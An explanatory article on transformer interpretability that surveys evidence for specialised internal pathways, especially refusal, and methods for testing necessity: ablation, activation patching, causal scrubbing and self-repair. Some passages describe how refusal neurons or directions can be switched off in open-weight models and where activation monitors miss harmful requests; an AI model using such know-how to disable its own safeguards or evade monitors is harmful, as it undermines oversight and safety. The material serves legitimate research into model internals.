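# Do transformer language models develop specialised internal pathways, and how can their necessity be tested?

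## What a specialised pathway in a language model would be

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind most current chat assistants, predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. The same network does arithmetic, recalls facts and refuses harmful requests. It might handle these jobs through different pathways, with one set of parts mostly serving recall and another mostly serving refusal. Or it might spread every job over the same parts, with several able to do each one. Researchers try to find out by disabling or altering parts of a trained model and observing which abilities fail. Interpreting these experiments requires some knowledge of the parts and a clear idea of what a claim of specialisation means.

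### The parts of a transformer

The model first splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every later component reads from and adds to. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, each with two stages.

The first stage is attention. Several attention heads work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to the current token and every earlier one, takes a weighted mix of the information at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The second stage is a feed-forward layer, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which passes the vector at each position separately through a wide row of simple units called neurons. According to *Understanding AI from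 the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), the rough division of labour is that attention routes information across positions, while feed-forward layers transform it and often retrieve stored facts. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Neither stage overwrites the vector; each adds to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation, the stream after layer L is

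h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h_0 is the token's starting vector, a_k is the output of the attention heads in layer k, and m_k is the output of the feed-forward layer. The attention term is itself a sum over heads, so the whole stream splits into contributions from single components. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A contribution stays in it until a later component cancels it, so a head in layer 5 can supply a feed-forward layer in layer 30 directly. A head also works in a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions, which lets two heads use the same stream without disturbing each other.

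Many routes are possible because components add their outputs together. Suppose two heads in different layers both add the same signal, one that marks a request as dangerous. A later component receives the total, so if one head drops out, the other's share still arrives. Information can also pass through any given block or skip it, so n blocks offer 2^n routes from input to output. The image classifier in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) had the same additive design, with 54 blocks. Deleting ten of them leaves 2^44 routes, about one in a thousand of the original number, yet the error rate stayed around 20%. Older image networks lacked this design, and removing one layer from them pushed the error above 80%, as *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) recounts. Language models also use the additive design, but only experiments on them can show how much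 damage they tolerate.

### Pathway, circuit, specialisation

A pathway is a set of components and connections along which information travels from input to output. The term is deliberately loose and covers anything from a single head with its connections to a long chain of layers. A circuit is a narrower concept, a small subgraph of components and connections that reproduces most of the model's performance on one task. Researchers judge a proposed circuit by how much of that performance it recovers on a set of test prompts. Its components don't have to be exclusive to the task, and the same heads may also belong to other circuits.

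A pathway is functionally specialised when it contributes much more to one kind of task than to others, and more to that task than comparable pathways do. If disabling a group of neurons lowers a model's score by 30 points on refusals and 1 point on arithmetic, that suggests specialisation, but refusals may be easy to disrupt by disabling any similar group. The result is stronger evidence if disabling an equal number of similar neurons elsewhere lowers the refusal score by only 2 points.

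Specialised parts need not be close together. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, defined modularity by two traits, the separability of components with different functions and their closeness in position. Functional specialisation, as used here, requires only separability. Neurons for quite different tasks can lie side by side in the same layer, so a researcher who removed whole layers could not tell their functions apart.

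### Four claims that are easy to run together

Refusal is a convenient test case. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and whether a model declined is usually easy to see. Someone who says that a model has a refusal pathway could mean any of the following:

- Readability: the relevant information can be read out at some place in the model.
- Concentration: much of the behaviour depends on activity at that place.
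- Specialisation: the place serves refusal more than it serves other behaviour.
- Necessity: refusal fails when the place's contribution is gone and the rest of the model remains.

Evidence for one of these does not establish the next, although it is often reported as if it did. Refusal is a counterexample at each step.

Readability is the easiest to show. A researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes the residual stream at one position and predicts a property, such as whether the request is harmful. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fitted probes on eight chat models, froze the probes, and applied them to 138 versions of those models further trained on harmless data such as general instructions and maths problems. At the last token of the request, the probes ranked a harmful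 request above a harmless one at least 99.87% of the time in every version. Harmfulness therefore stayed readable even in the 84 versions that had become markedly more willing to comply with harmful requests, one of which complied with 91.7% of them.

Refusal can be separated from the internal representation of harmfulness even without retraining. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave unmodified models access to software tools and instructions to use them. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmful tasks fell from 94.1% to 9.6%, while harmfulness remained highly readable in the residual stream.

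A toy network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows how this can happen. It takes three numbers i, j and k and has three internal units, which compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights on these units are 0, 1 and 0. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, and a probe on the third recovers k perfectly, but neither unit affects the answer. Trained networks can also retain unused information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes extract properties with high accuracy even when the task does not require those properties.

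There is direct evidence that models judge harm and produce refusals through separate internal representations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a different direction in the stream for each. Pushing a model's activity along the harmfulness direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing its judgement of harm. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which harm is detectable in the middle layers, but the large change that accompanies a refusal comes late and is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction. A probe for harm is therefore the wrong tool for locating where refusals come from.

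A signal that comes mostly from a few components comes closer to a specialised pathway. Because the residual stream is the sum of what the components write to it, researchers can take the refusal direction, usually the difference between the average streams on harmful and harmless prompts, and calculate how much each component adds to it. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) did this for four models. In two of them, a single early attention component added more than many components seven to ten layers closer to the point of measurement. These calculations describe how the signal builds up, and removing the direction then tests how much the model's behaviour depends on it.

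But a behaviour can be concentrated in a part of the model that also serves other behaviours. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech and responses to questions too incomplete to answer. When they removed one direction computed from a mixture of all eleven, refusals fell broadly across the categories. Much of the refusal of harmful requests therefore passes through that direction, but so does non-compliance with harmless requests. The degree of specialisation depended on which direction they removed. A direction computed from safety prompts alone was more selective. Removing it made safety refusals collapse but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

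Readers are most often misled when a pathway is specialised but not necessary. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) studied models that accept images as well as text and found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total, that respond selectively to unsafe text requests. Switching them off changed scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, by at most 0.3 points in the seven models with completed runs, so the neurons matter far more to refusal than to general ability. But refusals fell by only 9 to 33%. Repeated searches also found neurons that the dominant ones had masked. In one model, the first three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Part of the drop in refusals may even be a loss of stock refusal phrases, which would mean the neurons were less necessary than the drop suggests.

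Necessity is therefore the most demanding claim about the behaviour itself, but it does not imply the others. Deleting the final matrix, which produces the token scores, would end all refusals along with everything else the model does, so that matrix is necessary for refusal but not specialised for it. Showing that a model has a dedicated refusal pathway requires establishing specialisation and necessity separately.

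### Emergent, built-in and imposed specialisation

A pathway's origin also matters. Some specialisation emerges when developers train an ordinary model on ordinary text, and researchers discover it later. The broadest evidence comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. In six models, they identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. Disrupting one task's neurons cut accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% elsewhere. The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but the domains had few neurons in common.

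Overlap figures alone would be weaker evidence, because Pochinkov and colleagues found that some of the overlap pattern between tasks was already present in untrained networks with random weights. Han and colleagues base their argument on the disruption results and a check on GPT-2, an old and weak model that could not do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed the split between language and the rest, but no finer separation among the kinds of reasoning.

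Other modules are built in. A designer adds a memory table, or a set of expert sub-networks with a router that sends each token to a few of them, and training determines how the model uses the module, if at all. Some added modules have a gate, a learned number that scales how much of the module's output enters the residual stream. If that number is close to zero after training, the module has almost no effect on the answer. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether a trained model uses a module designed as a memory to remember anything.

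A training method can also impose specialisation by confining the updates from chosen data to chosen weights. Training can also have the opposite effect. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly switches off the neurons that best distinguish harmful requests during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway, which spreads the signal over more neurons. Neither result shows how a model organises itself without such interventions.

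The boundary between emergent and imposed specialisation is not sharp. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five related calculations and added a penalty on the connection weights, without specifying how the network should be divided. They scored how far each weight's influence was limited to a single calculation. In the deepest block of weights, the median score was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a fairly strong one. The first block stayed largely shared throughout.

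### Reasons to expect separation, and reasons to expect sharing

The main argument for separation is that it reduces interference. In Han and colleagues' example, predicting a word near the end of a detective novel may take deduction, a sense of people's motives and some physics. If these computations used the same neurons, their signals could interfere with each other. Training would also be harder, because an update that improves one skill disturbs the weights that another relies on. Separate neurons would protect against both problems. This plausibly explains the separation Han and colleagues found, but their experiments don't establish its cause.

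The first argument for sharing is efficiency, since every task requires parsing the sentence and the model need only learn that once. Space in the residual stream is also scarce. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, as Elhage and colleagues calculate, a hundred times as many neurons as there are dimensions have already written to it. Many researchers suspect that models use superposition, packing more features into the stream than it has dimensions and accepting some overlap. Redundancy also makes a model more robust, since no single failure is fatal. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments on attention heads and reports that heads do develop recognisable linguistic roles, but that models still work after most of them are removed. If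 two heads do the same job, removing only one may have little effect, which makes it look unimportant.

Both expectations can be right about different parts of one model. In the small networks of Shi and colleagues, early weights were shared and late ones were selective. In the large models, only the language neurons were substantially present in the early layers, which is consistent with a shared parsing stage followed by more separate kinds of reasoning. The remaining disagreement is about how much separation there is, at what depth it occurs, and whether the model has backups for the specialised parts.

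The answer affects what people can safely do with a model. An auditor would want to know if refusals depend on a few neurons, because anyone who holds the weights of an openly released model can switch those neurons off. An editor who wants to delete dangerous knowledge has to address every route that carries it, and Barez and colleagues caution that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate. A monitor's accuracy can depend on where in the text it reads the model's activations. In fine-tuned models whose refusals had weakened, the frozen probes of Cao and colleagues missed at most 3% of harmful requests when applied at the end of the request, but a median of 39% when applied at the last token before the answer with the original threshold.

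## How to test whether a pathway is necessary

A test of necessity compares a trained model with a copy of it in which one pathway no longer makes its normal contribution. Call the pathway P, the task T, and whatever the researcher puts in place of P's output r. The basic measure is then

damage = performance of the intact model on T − performance on T with P's output replaced by r

If a model answers 90% of recall questions correctly before the replacement and 60% after it, the damage is 30 percentage points. The replacement leaves the model's weights unchanged, but later components receive a different residual stream and may respond differently.

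Whether a pathway appears necessary depends partly on how performance is measured. Accuracy changes only when answers flip between right and wrong, while the log-probability of the correct answer also falls when the model becomes less confident in it, so a pathway can look important on one measure and unimportant on the other. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson compare the altered model's predictions with the intact model's instead of with the correct answers. This makes sense when the aim is to explain what a model does, including its mistakes.

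The choice of r causes more trouble. Later components always receive some value, and even leaving P's term out of the sum amounts to adding zero. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm from a replacement. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may carry false information or put later components in a state that never arose in training. Only deletion is relevant to whether the model needed the information P carried about the input, but the measured damage includes both kinds of harm.

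### Four replacements

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so this is the same as deleting the component (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*). It removes both the output's variation between inputs and its usual level. If later components have adapted to a value that stays near 10, zero is far from what they normally receive, and they may fail for that reason alone. Zero ablation therefore tends to make components look more necessary than they are.

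Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes the variation between inputs but keeps the average as a fixed bias term. It misleads when the average is an abnormal value for the component. For example, a component that outputs only −1 or +1, about equally often, has a mean near 0, which it never produces. The choice of reference set also matters, because an average over prompts that all ask for a person's name may still carry the information that the answer is a name.

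García-Carrasco and colleagues compared mean ablation with zero ablation on GPT-2 Small, using the task of predicting the third letter of an acronym. Their algorithm worked backwards from the last layer, ablating one component at a time and permanently removing it if the predictions barely changed. With mean ablation, they could shrink the model by 33%, keeping only two attention heads and all the feed-forward layers, and it still answered every test item correctly. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed once they had removed more than about 20% of the model. A researcher using zero ablation would therefore have concluded that the task needs many more components.

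Scrambling replaces a component's output with one that it produced on another input, so the values are unrelated to the current prompt but keep their normal range and variation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* gives the main argument for this method. People who call a component unimportant usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, and scrambling removes just that information. Inserting enormous numbers would instead test whether the model uses the output at all, and would break almost any model.

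Scrambling can mislead the model because the replacement carries real information about the wrong input. If a head passes on the name John instead of Mary, the model may confidently answer John, when it could have made a sensible guess without a name. Scrambling may also give parts of the model combinations of signals that never normally occur together.

The measured effect of an ablation can depend heavily on which values replace the originals. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with mean ablation, 48% with zeros, and between 18% and 27% with three kinds of scrambling. The scrambled values came from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, which are harsher substitutes than other prompts of the same kind. Scrambling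 is not always the most damaging method, however. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, values from random tokens gave the lowest loss of any method when 90% of the neurons were ablated.

Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's own proposal, uses the constant that does the least damage on the task:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average difference between the intact model's predictions and its predictions with P's output fixed at a

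Researchers find a*, the constant replacement that does the least damage on average, by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average. Such a replacement is either one constant or a random draw from many, and a random draw does at least as much damage on average as the best constant among them. Any extra damage from zeros, means or scrambled values must therefore come from spoofing.

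Li and Janson measured how much of the damage from ablation comes from the replacement value rather than from the loss of information. They tested GPT-2 Small on prompts in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model must name the recipient. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 17.7% as much as scrambling. The replacement value thus accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the typical damage from zero ablation.

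Because the optimal constant is fitted to the task, it can supply a good default answer. If "yes" is correct 80% of the time, a constant that pushes the model towards "yes" will let it score 80% with no information about the question. The constant also differs from task to task, so comparing damage across tasks means comparing the effects of different interventions.

### Scrambling a whole hypothesis

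Causal scrubbing uses scrambling to test a complete explanation of how a model does something, rather than the role of a single component. Suppose a network reads three numbers and should report whether either of the first two exceeds 3. A researcher proposes that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, a later component combines the two results, and component C plays no part.

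If this hypothesis is correct, certain swaps should not affect the model's performance. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so A's output on one should work equally well on the other. C's output can come from any input, as can everything inside A that is computed from the second and third numbers. The algorithm works back from the output, choosing a random permitted replacement at each step. It makes all these swaps together, repeats the process for many inputs, and compares the average performance with the original. A fall in performance means that the hypothesis omits something the model uses.

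Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A hypothesis in which every detail matters permits no real swaps and passes trivially, so a pass supports a hypothesis only when it makes specific claims. Redwood Research also acknowledges that the test cannot eliminate every wrong hypothesis. The test checks whether inputs that should be interchangeable at a component are, and different hypotheses may imply the same groups of interchangeable inputs.

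### A worked example

Suppose a component outputs 10 + s, where s is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest. Task 1 depends on the sign of (output − 10), which equals s. Task 2 does not depend on s, but the model can perform it only if the output exceeds 5.

| Replacement | Value that later components read | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 or 11, matching the input | 100% | works |
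| Zero | 0 | 50% | fails |
| Mean | 10 | 50% | works |
| Scrambled | 9 or 11, from another input | 50% | works |
| Optimal constant | a constant fitted to each task | 50% | works |

All the replacements reduce task 1 to chance, which indicates that the task needs the component. With a zero, (output − 10) is always −10, so the model always answers "minus" and is right half the time. With the mean, the difference is 0, so the answer is a guess. With scrambling, the difference has a clear sign, but it belongs to some other input.

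Task 2 needs only a number above 5 from the component, regardless of what that number indicates about the input, and only setting the component's output to zero breaks it. A researcher who used no other method would conclude that both tasks depend on the component, and perhaps that it is necessary for everything the model does.

If the component instead outputs 10 on every input, zeroing it still breaks task 2, but mean ablation and scrambling change nothing, because the average output and the output on any other input are also 10. Task 2 depends on this constant value, which carries no information about the input.

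Some activations in real models are nearly constant. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a few very large numbers in the residual stream, mostly at the first token and at punctuation. The largest in LLaMA2-7B varies little from text to text and averages about 2,557, while the median magnitude is 0.2. Setting four of these numbers to zero in an early layer raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five sets of questions from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same four numbers to their means left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%.

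Zeroing massive activations does not damage every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a wide range of models. Zeroing the activations raised perplexity on Wikipedia text about tenfold in Falcon-7B and from 5 to nearly 9,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, but changed it by less than 1% in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. Replacing them with their mean values was almost always harmless. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models depend on these activations, so researchers have to test each model separately.

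### Selectivity, matched controls and double dissociation

A claim of specialisation requires two further measurements, the damage to other tasks and the damage from other components.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, defines selectivity as the damage to the target task minus the largest damage to any other task tested. Using the largest value prevents many unaffected tasks from hiding a badly damaged one. Quirke zeroed attention heads in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested the models on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, clock times and factual recall. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of correct clock-time answers by 1.875, cutting their probability by a factor of about 6.5. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486, a factor of about 1.6, so the selectivity score was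 1.389. Of 18 combinations of model and task, 13 had a cleanly selective set of five heads.

The selectivity score depends on which other tasks the researcher includes. One Qwen head dominated the arithmetic results and looked selective in the original screen. When Quirke added tests of the model's generated text, the head's effect on exact answers was not specific to arithmetic.

A matched random control applies the same intervention to an equal number of randomly chosen, otherwise similar components. Redwood Research cites an example from Nanda and Lieberum's study of a small network that adds numbers on a clock face. By Redwood's account, the network uses a few key frequencies. Zeroing those greatly increased the errors, while zeroing other frequencies at random had no effect.

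It is difficult to choose a control that is otherwise similar. Sun and colleagues also zeroed an equal number of activations of about median size, and performance did not drop. This rules out the possibility that zeroing any four activations ruins the model. But setting 0.2 to zero disturbs the residual stream about ten thousand times less than setting 2,557 to zero, so the control does not rule out the possibility that any disturbance as large as the second would ruin the model. A stricter control would change four ordinary activations by as much as the zeroing changed the massive ones.

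One random set is also too few, because the damage varies between random sets. Testing several shows where the chosen set falls within that spread. Quirke's audit found that the selected heads did unusual damage compared with random sets. In several Llama and Mistral cases, however, the spread was wide, and the effects did not come from a few standout heads.

Some tasks are more easily disrupted than others. Suppose damaging pathway A lowers a model's translation score by 40 points and its arithmetic score by 2. Pathway A may serve translation, or translation may be sensitive to any damage. Researchers can test this by looking for a double dissociation, in which damaging A impairs translation and spares arithmetic, while damaging another pathway, B, does the reverse. If damaging B lowers the arithmetic score by 35 points and the translation score by 3, fragility cannot explain both results,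 because each task is largely unaffected by the damage that impairs the other.

A double dissociation shows that two tasks depend on different parts of a model, but the tasks may still share many other parts. Flaws in the ablation method also affect the result. For example, suppose two components always output 10, and translation works only if the first outputs more than 5, while arithmetic works only if the second does. Zeroing each component in turn would break one task and spare the other, producing a perfect double dissociation even though neither component processes anything.

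### Removing a part and training without it

Every test so far starts with a trained model. Ablating part of that model measures how much it came to rely on the part during training, but a model trained without the part might have performed just as well. To find out, a researcher has to train another model without it and compare the two.

Sun and colleagues tested whether models need massive activations. They suspected that models develop them because attention needs a fixed bias and the standard design does not provide one. So they trained a GPT-2 with an extra learned bias in each attention head, alongside a standard GPT-2 and one with an extra token at the start of each text. All three performed equally well, but the model with the extra biases never developed massive activations because those biases served the same function.

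The training experiment used a small GPT-2, and GPT-2 is one of the models in which Owen and colleagues found zeroing massive activations almost harmless. The experiment therefore does not show that LLaMA2-7B, which collapses when its massive activations are zeroed, could have been trained to work without them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) provides more general evidence. It also covers attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning, and reports that suitable choices of design and training can suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without making a model worse at predicting text.

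Whether a model needs a part can also depend on its architecture and the task. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that sinks are necessary in models that use softmax, the standard formula that makes attention weights add up to 1, on tasks where the right behaviour depends on a trigger. Sinks may still be dispensable for ordinary text prediction, or in models with a different attention mechanism.

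The effect of a change also depends on its timing. Adding gates to the attention heads is one way to eliminate attention sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that gates improve performance when they are present from the start of training, but that adding them during fine-tuning can disrupt what the model has already learned. Conversely, a part might help other components develop and then stop contributing. Removing it from the finished model would then do no harm, but training without it would produce a worse model.

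### Why a successful patch does not show necessity

Many claims about pathways rest on activation patching, which copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component with its saved values. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the component carries information about the landmark. Because the prompts are otherwise alike, the test does not pick out components that only recognise English or a question about a place.

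Copying activity between two runs of a model can test either sufficiency or necessity, depending on the direction. The clean run uses a prompt that produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted run uses one that does not. Denoising copies clean activity into the corrupted run to test whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activity into the clean run to test whether the original activity was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Noising is a form of scrambling in which the researcher picks the corrupted prompt by hand. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score answers, labels the two directions the same way.

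Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. Suppose component C produces the answer only if both A and B are active. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so each is necessary. Denoising A alone doesn't restore it, because B is still corrupted, so A is not sufficient. Now suppose C produces the answer if either A or B is active. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, so each is sufficient. Noising only one doesn't break it, because the other still works, so neither is necessary individually, although the pair is. Self-repair can hide a component's normal role in a similar way, because other components partly compensate when it is ablated.

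*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining the results of denoising and noising, because noising alone would miss both redundant components in the second circuit. Denoising alone would find both, but a researcher who relied on it could easily call either one the mechanism.

Denoising can also exaggerate the role of late components. In Heimersheim and Nanda's imagined circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's clean output brings back "Prize" even though the head is still corrupted, because that output already includes the head's contribution. The neuron's output is therefore sufficient, but the neuron could not produce it in an ordinary run without the head.

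In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place this mistake within a general theory of causal claims. A patching experiment shows that changing a set of components shifts the model's output on average over some prompts. Calling that set "the mechanism" implies that the behaviour would have failed without it and that no other set could produce the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the methods supported. They attribute this largely to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable experiments.

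They consider a pathway necessary for a particular prompt if the output would have been different without its components. Average accuracy can hide which prompts depend on the pathway. For example, a 10-point fall could mean that the pathway is indispensable for one kind of prompt that makes up a tenth of the test set, and irrelevant to the rest. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that a patching result holds only for the kinds of prompts that the researcher tried.

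A researcher can rerun a neural network on exactly the same input with one thing changed, which most subjects of causal research don't allow. But the result still depends on what replaces the component and on what else stays fixed. In the worked example, zeroing the component makes task 1 answer "minus" every time, which is wrong whenever s is +1 and right whenever s is −1. A prompt-by-prompt check would suggest that the component is necessary only when s is +1. Replacing its output with 20 would give the opposite pattern. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask for a model of the system that specifies what is held fixed. They consider it an open question under what conditions patching a transformer gives the same answer as the counterfactual.

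### Necessary parts whose computation does not transfer

Quirke found that a component can pass several tests without determining which computation the model performs.All of the following can be true of such a component: removing it selectively damages one task, a probe can read the task from its activity, and restoring its original activity repairs the damage. Quirke tested whether this evidence was sufficient by transplanting the component's activity into a prompt that requires a different computation.

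The clearest case is the leading head in the set of five that Qwen needs for clock-time questions. Quirke zeroed the head everywhere, then restored its original activity only while the model read the prompt, which repaired 82% of the damage. Restoring it only at the answer repaired 6%. The head therefore acts before the answer begins, when an instruction to add or subtract should take effect.

Quirke then copied the head's activity from a prompt asking for time addition into a matched prompt asking for subtraction. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. The rise was larger, at 1.338, in a control where the two prompts asked for the same computation and differed only in wording. The copied activity therefore carried general information about the other prompt rather than anything specific to addition.

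None of the other heads or sets of heads that Quirke reports in detail transferred a computation cleanly either. Some transplants had almost no effect, some pushed the answer the wrong way, and some did no more than the controls. A further test used prompts such as (a + b) × c, where a direction in Qwen's residual stream clearly distinguished inner addition from inner subtraction. Adding that direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts to switch addition to subtraction and 32 to do the reverse, although the intervention barely affected the model in one of these two cases.

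A transferable signal may still exist despite these failures. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and the main experiments covered attention heads, not feed-forward layers. Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a signal known to be present. When a prompt left the task open, inserting a direction derived from worked examples raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly instructed the model to do the opposite, and the head transplants were meant to override such an instruction. In a toy transformer trained to add and subtract, a related intervention overrode the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest control, but only one of three training runs had produced a compact signal to move. A later section describes a transplant with three possible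 answers, which makes such outcomes easier to distinguish.

The worked example shows how a component can pass every test except the last. Zeroing the component that outputs 10 + s makes the model fail task 2, a probe can read s from the component, and restoring its output restores performance. But transplanting its output from an input where s is +1 to one where s is −1 changes nothing, because task 2 never uses s. Qwen's clock-time head must do more than supply a constant, since transplanting its activity shifted the scores. However, Quirke established necessity by zeroing the heads, so part of the damage may come from losing a constant. Mean ablation of the same heads would show how much.

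## A name-copying circuit and its backups

The name-copying heads of GPT-2 small write the right answer into the residual stream, yet the model still gives that answer when researchers remove them. Quirke's clock-time head, by contrast, was necessary for a task, although transplanting its activity did not change which computation the model performed.

In indirect object identification, a model should continue a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. They measured the margin between the model's scores for the two names, which in this example is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 prompts with varying names, places and objects, the margin averaged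 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

### How the circuit finds the name

Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Information moves through the main groups as follows:

1. At the second "John", two duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Two induction heads supply the same position less directly. They attend to "went", the word after the first "John", where previous-token heads have already left information about "John".
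2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy the position signal from there, along with a weaker signal that carries the name itself.
3. Three name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the earlier names. The S-inhibition signal steers them away from "John", so "Mary" receives 0.59 of their attention on average.
4. The name movers copy the name they attend to, which raises the score of "Mary".

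Two other heads, the negative name movers, copy names with the sign reversed, which lowers the score of "Mary". They may keep the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, then repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%.

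The three name movers produce most of the margin, but when Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with averages taken over prompts containing three unrelated names, the margin fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, were now writing "Mary". In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied "John". Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so favours robustness.

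### Direct and total effects

The name movers look important or unimportant depending on which of two effects a researcher measures. A component's direct effect is the change in the output when a researcher replaces that component's activity and holds every other component at its normal value. Its total effect is the change when all later components are free to respond:

total effect = direct effect + effect of changes in later components

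An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2. Later components have made up the other 0.3, which is the amount of self-repair.

The direct effect is not always the better measure, because it can miss heads that act through other heads. The S-inhibition heads have a small direct effect but a large total effect, since they influence the final scores mainly by redirecting the name movers' attention. Self-repair causes the opposite discrepancy, a large direct effect with a small total effect.

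McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for that discrepancy in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport a person played. They scrambled one attention or feed-forward layer at a time with values from 15 other prompts, and recorded what every layer contributed to the model's preferred token before and after. When they scrambled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The responses were also predictable from the size of the direct effect, which explained 92% of the variation at layer 23 of 32. The developers had trained this model without dropout, so self-repair does not require it.

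Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on factual prompts, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was partial and inconsistent. The loss of a given head might be barely repaired on one token and overcompensated on another, so that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's score.

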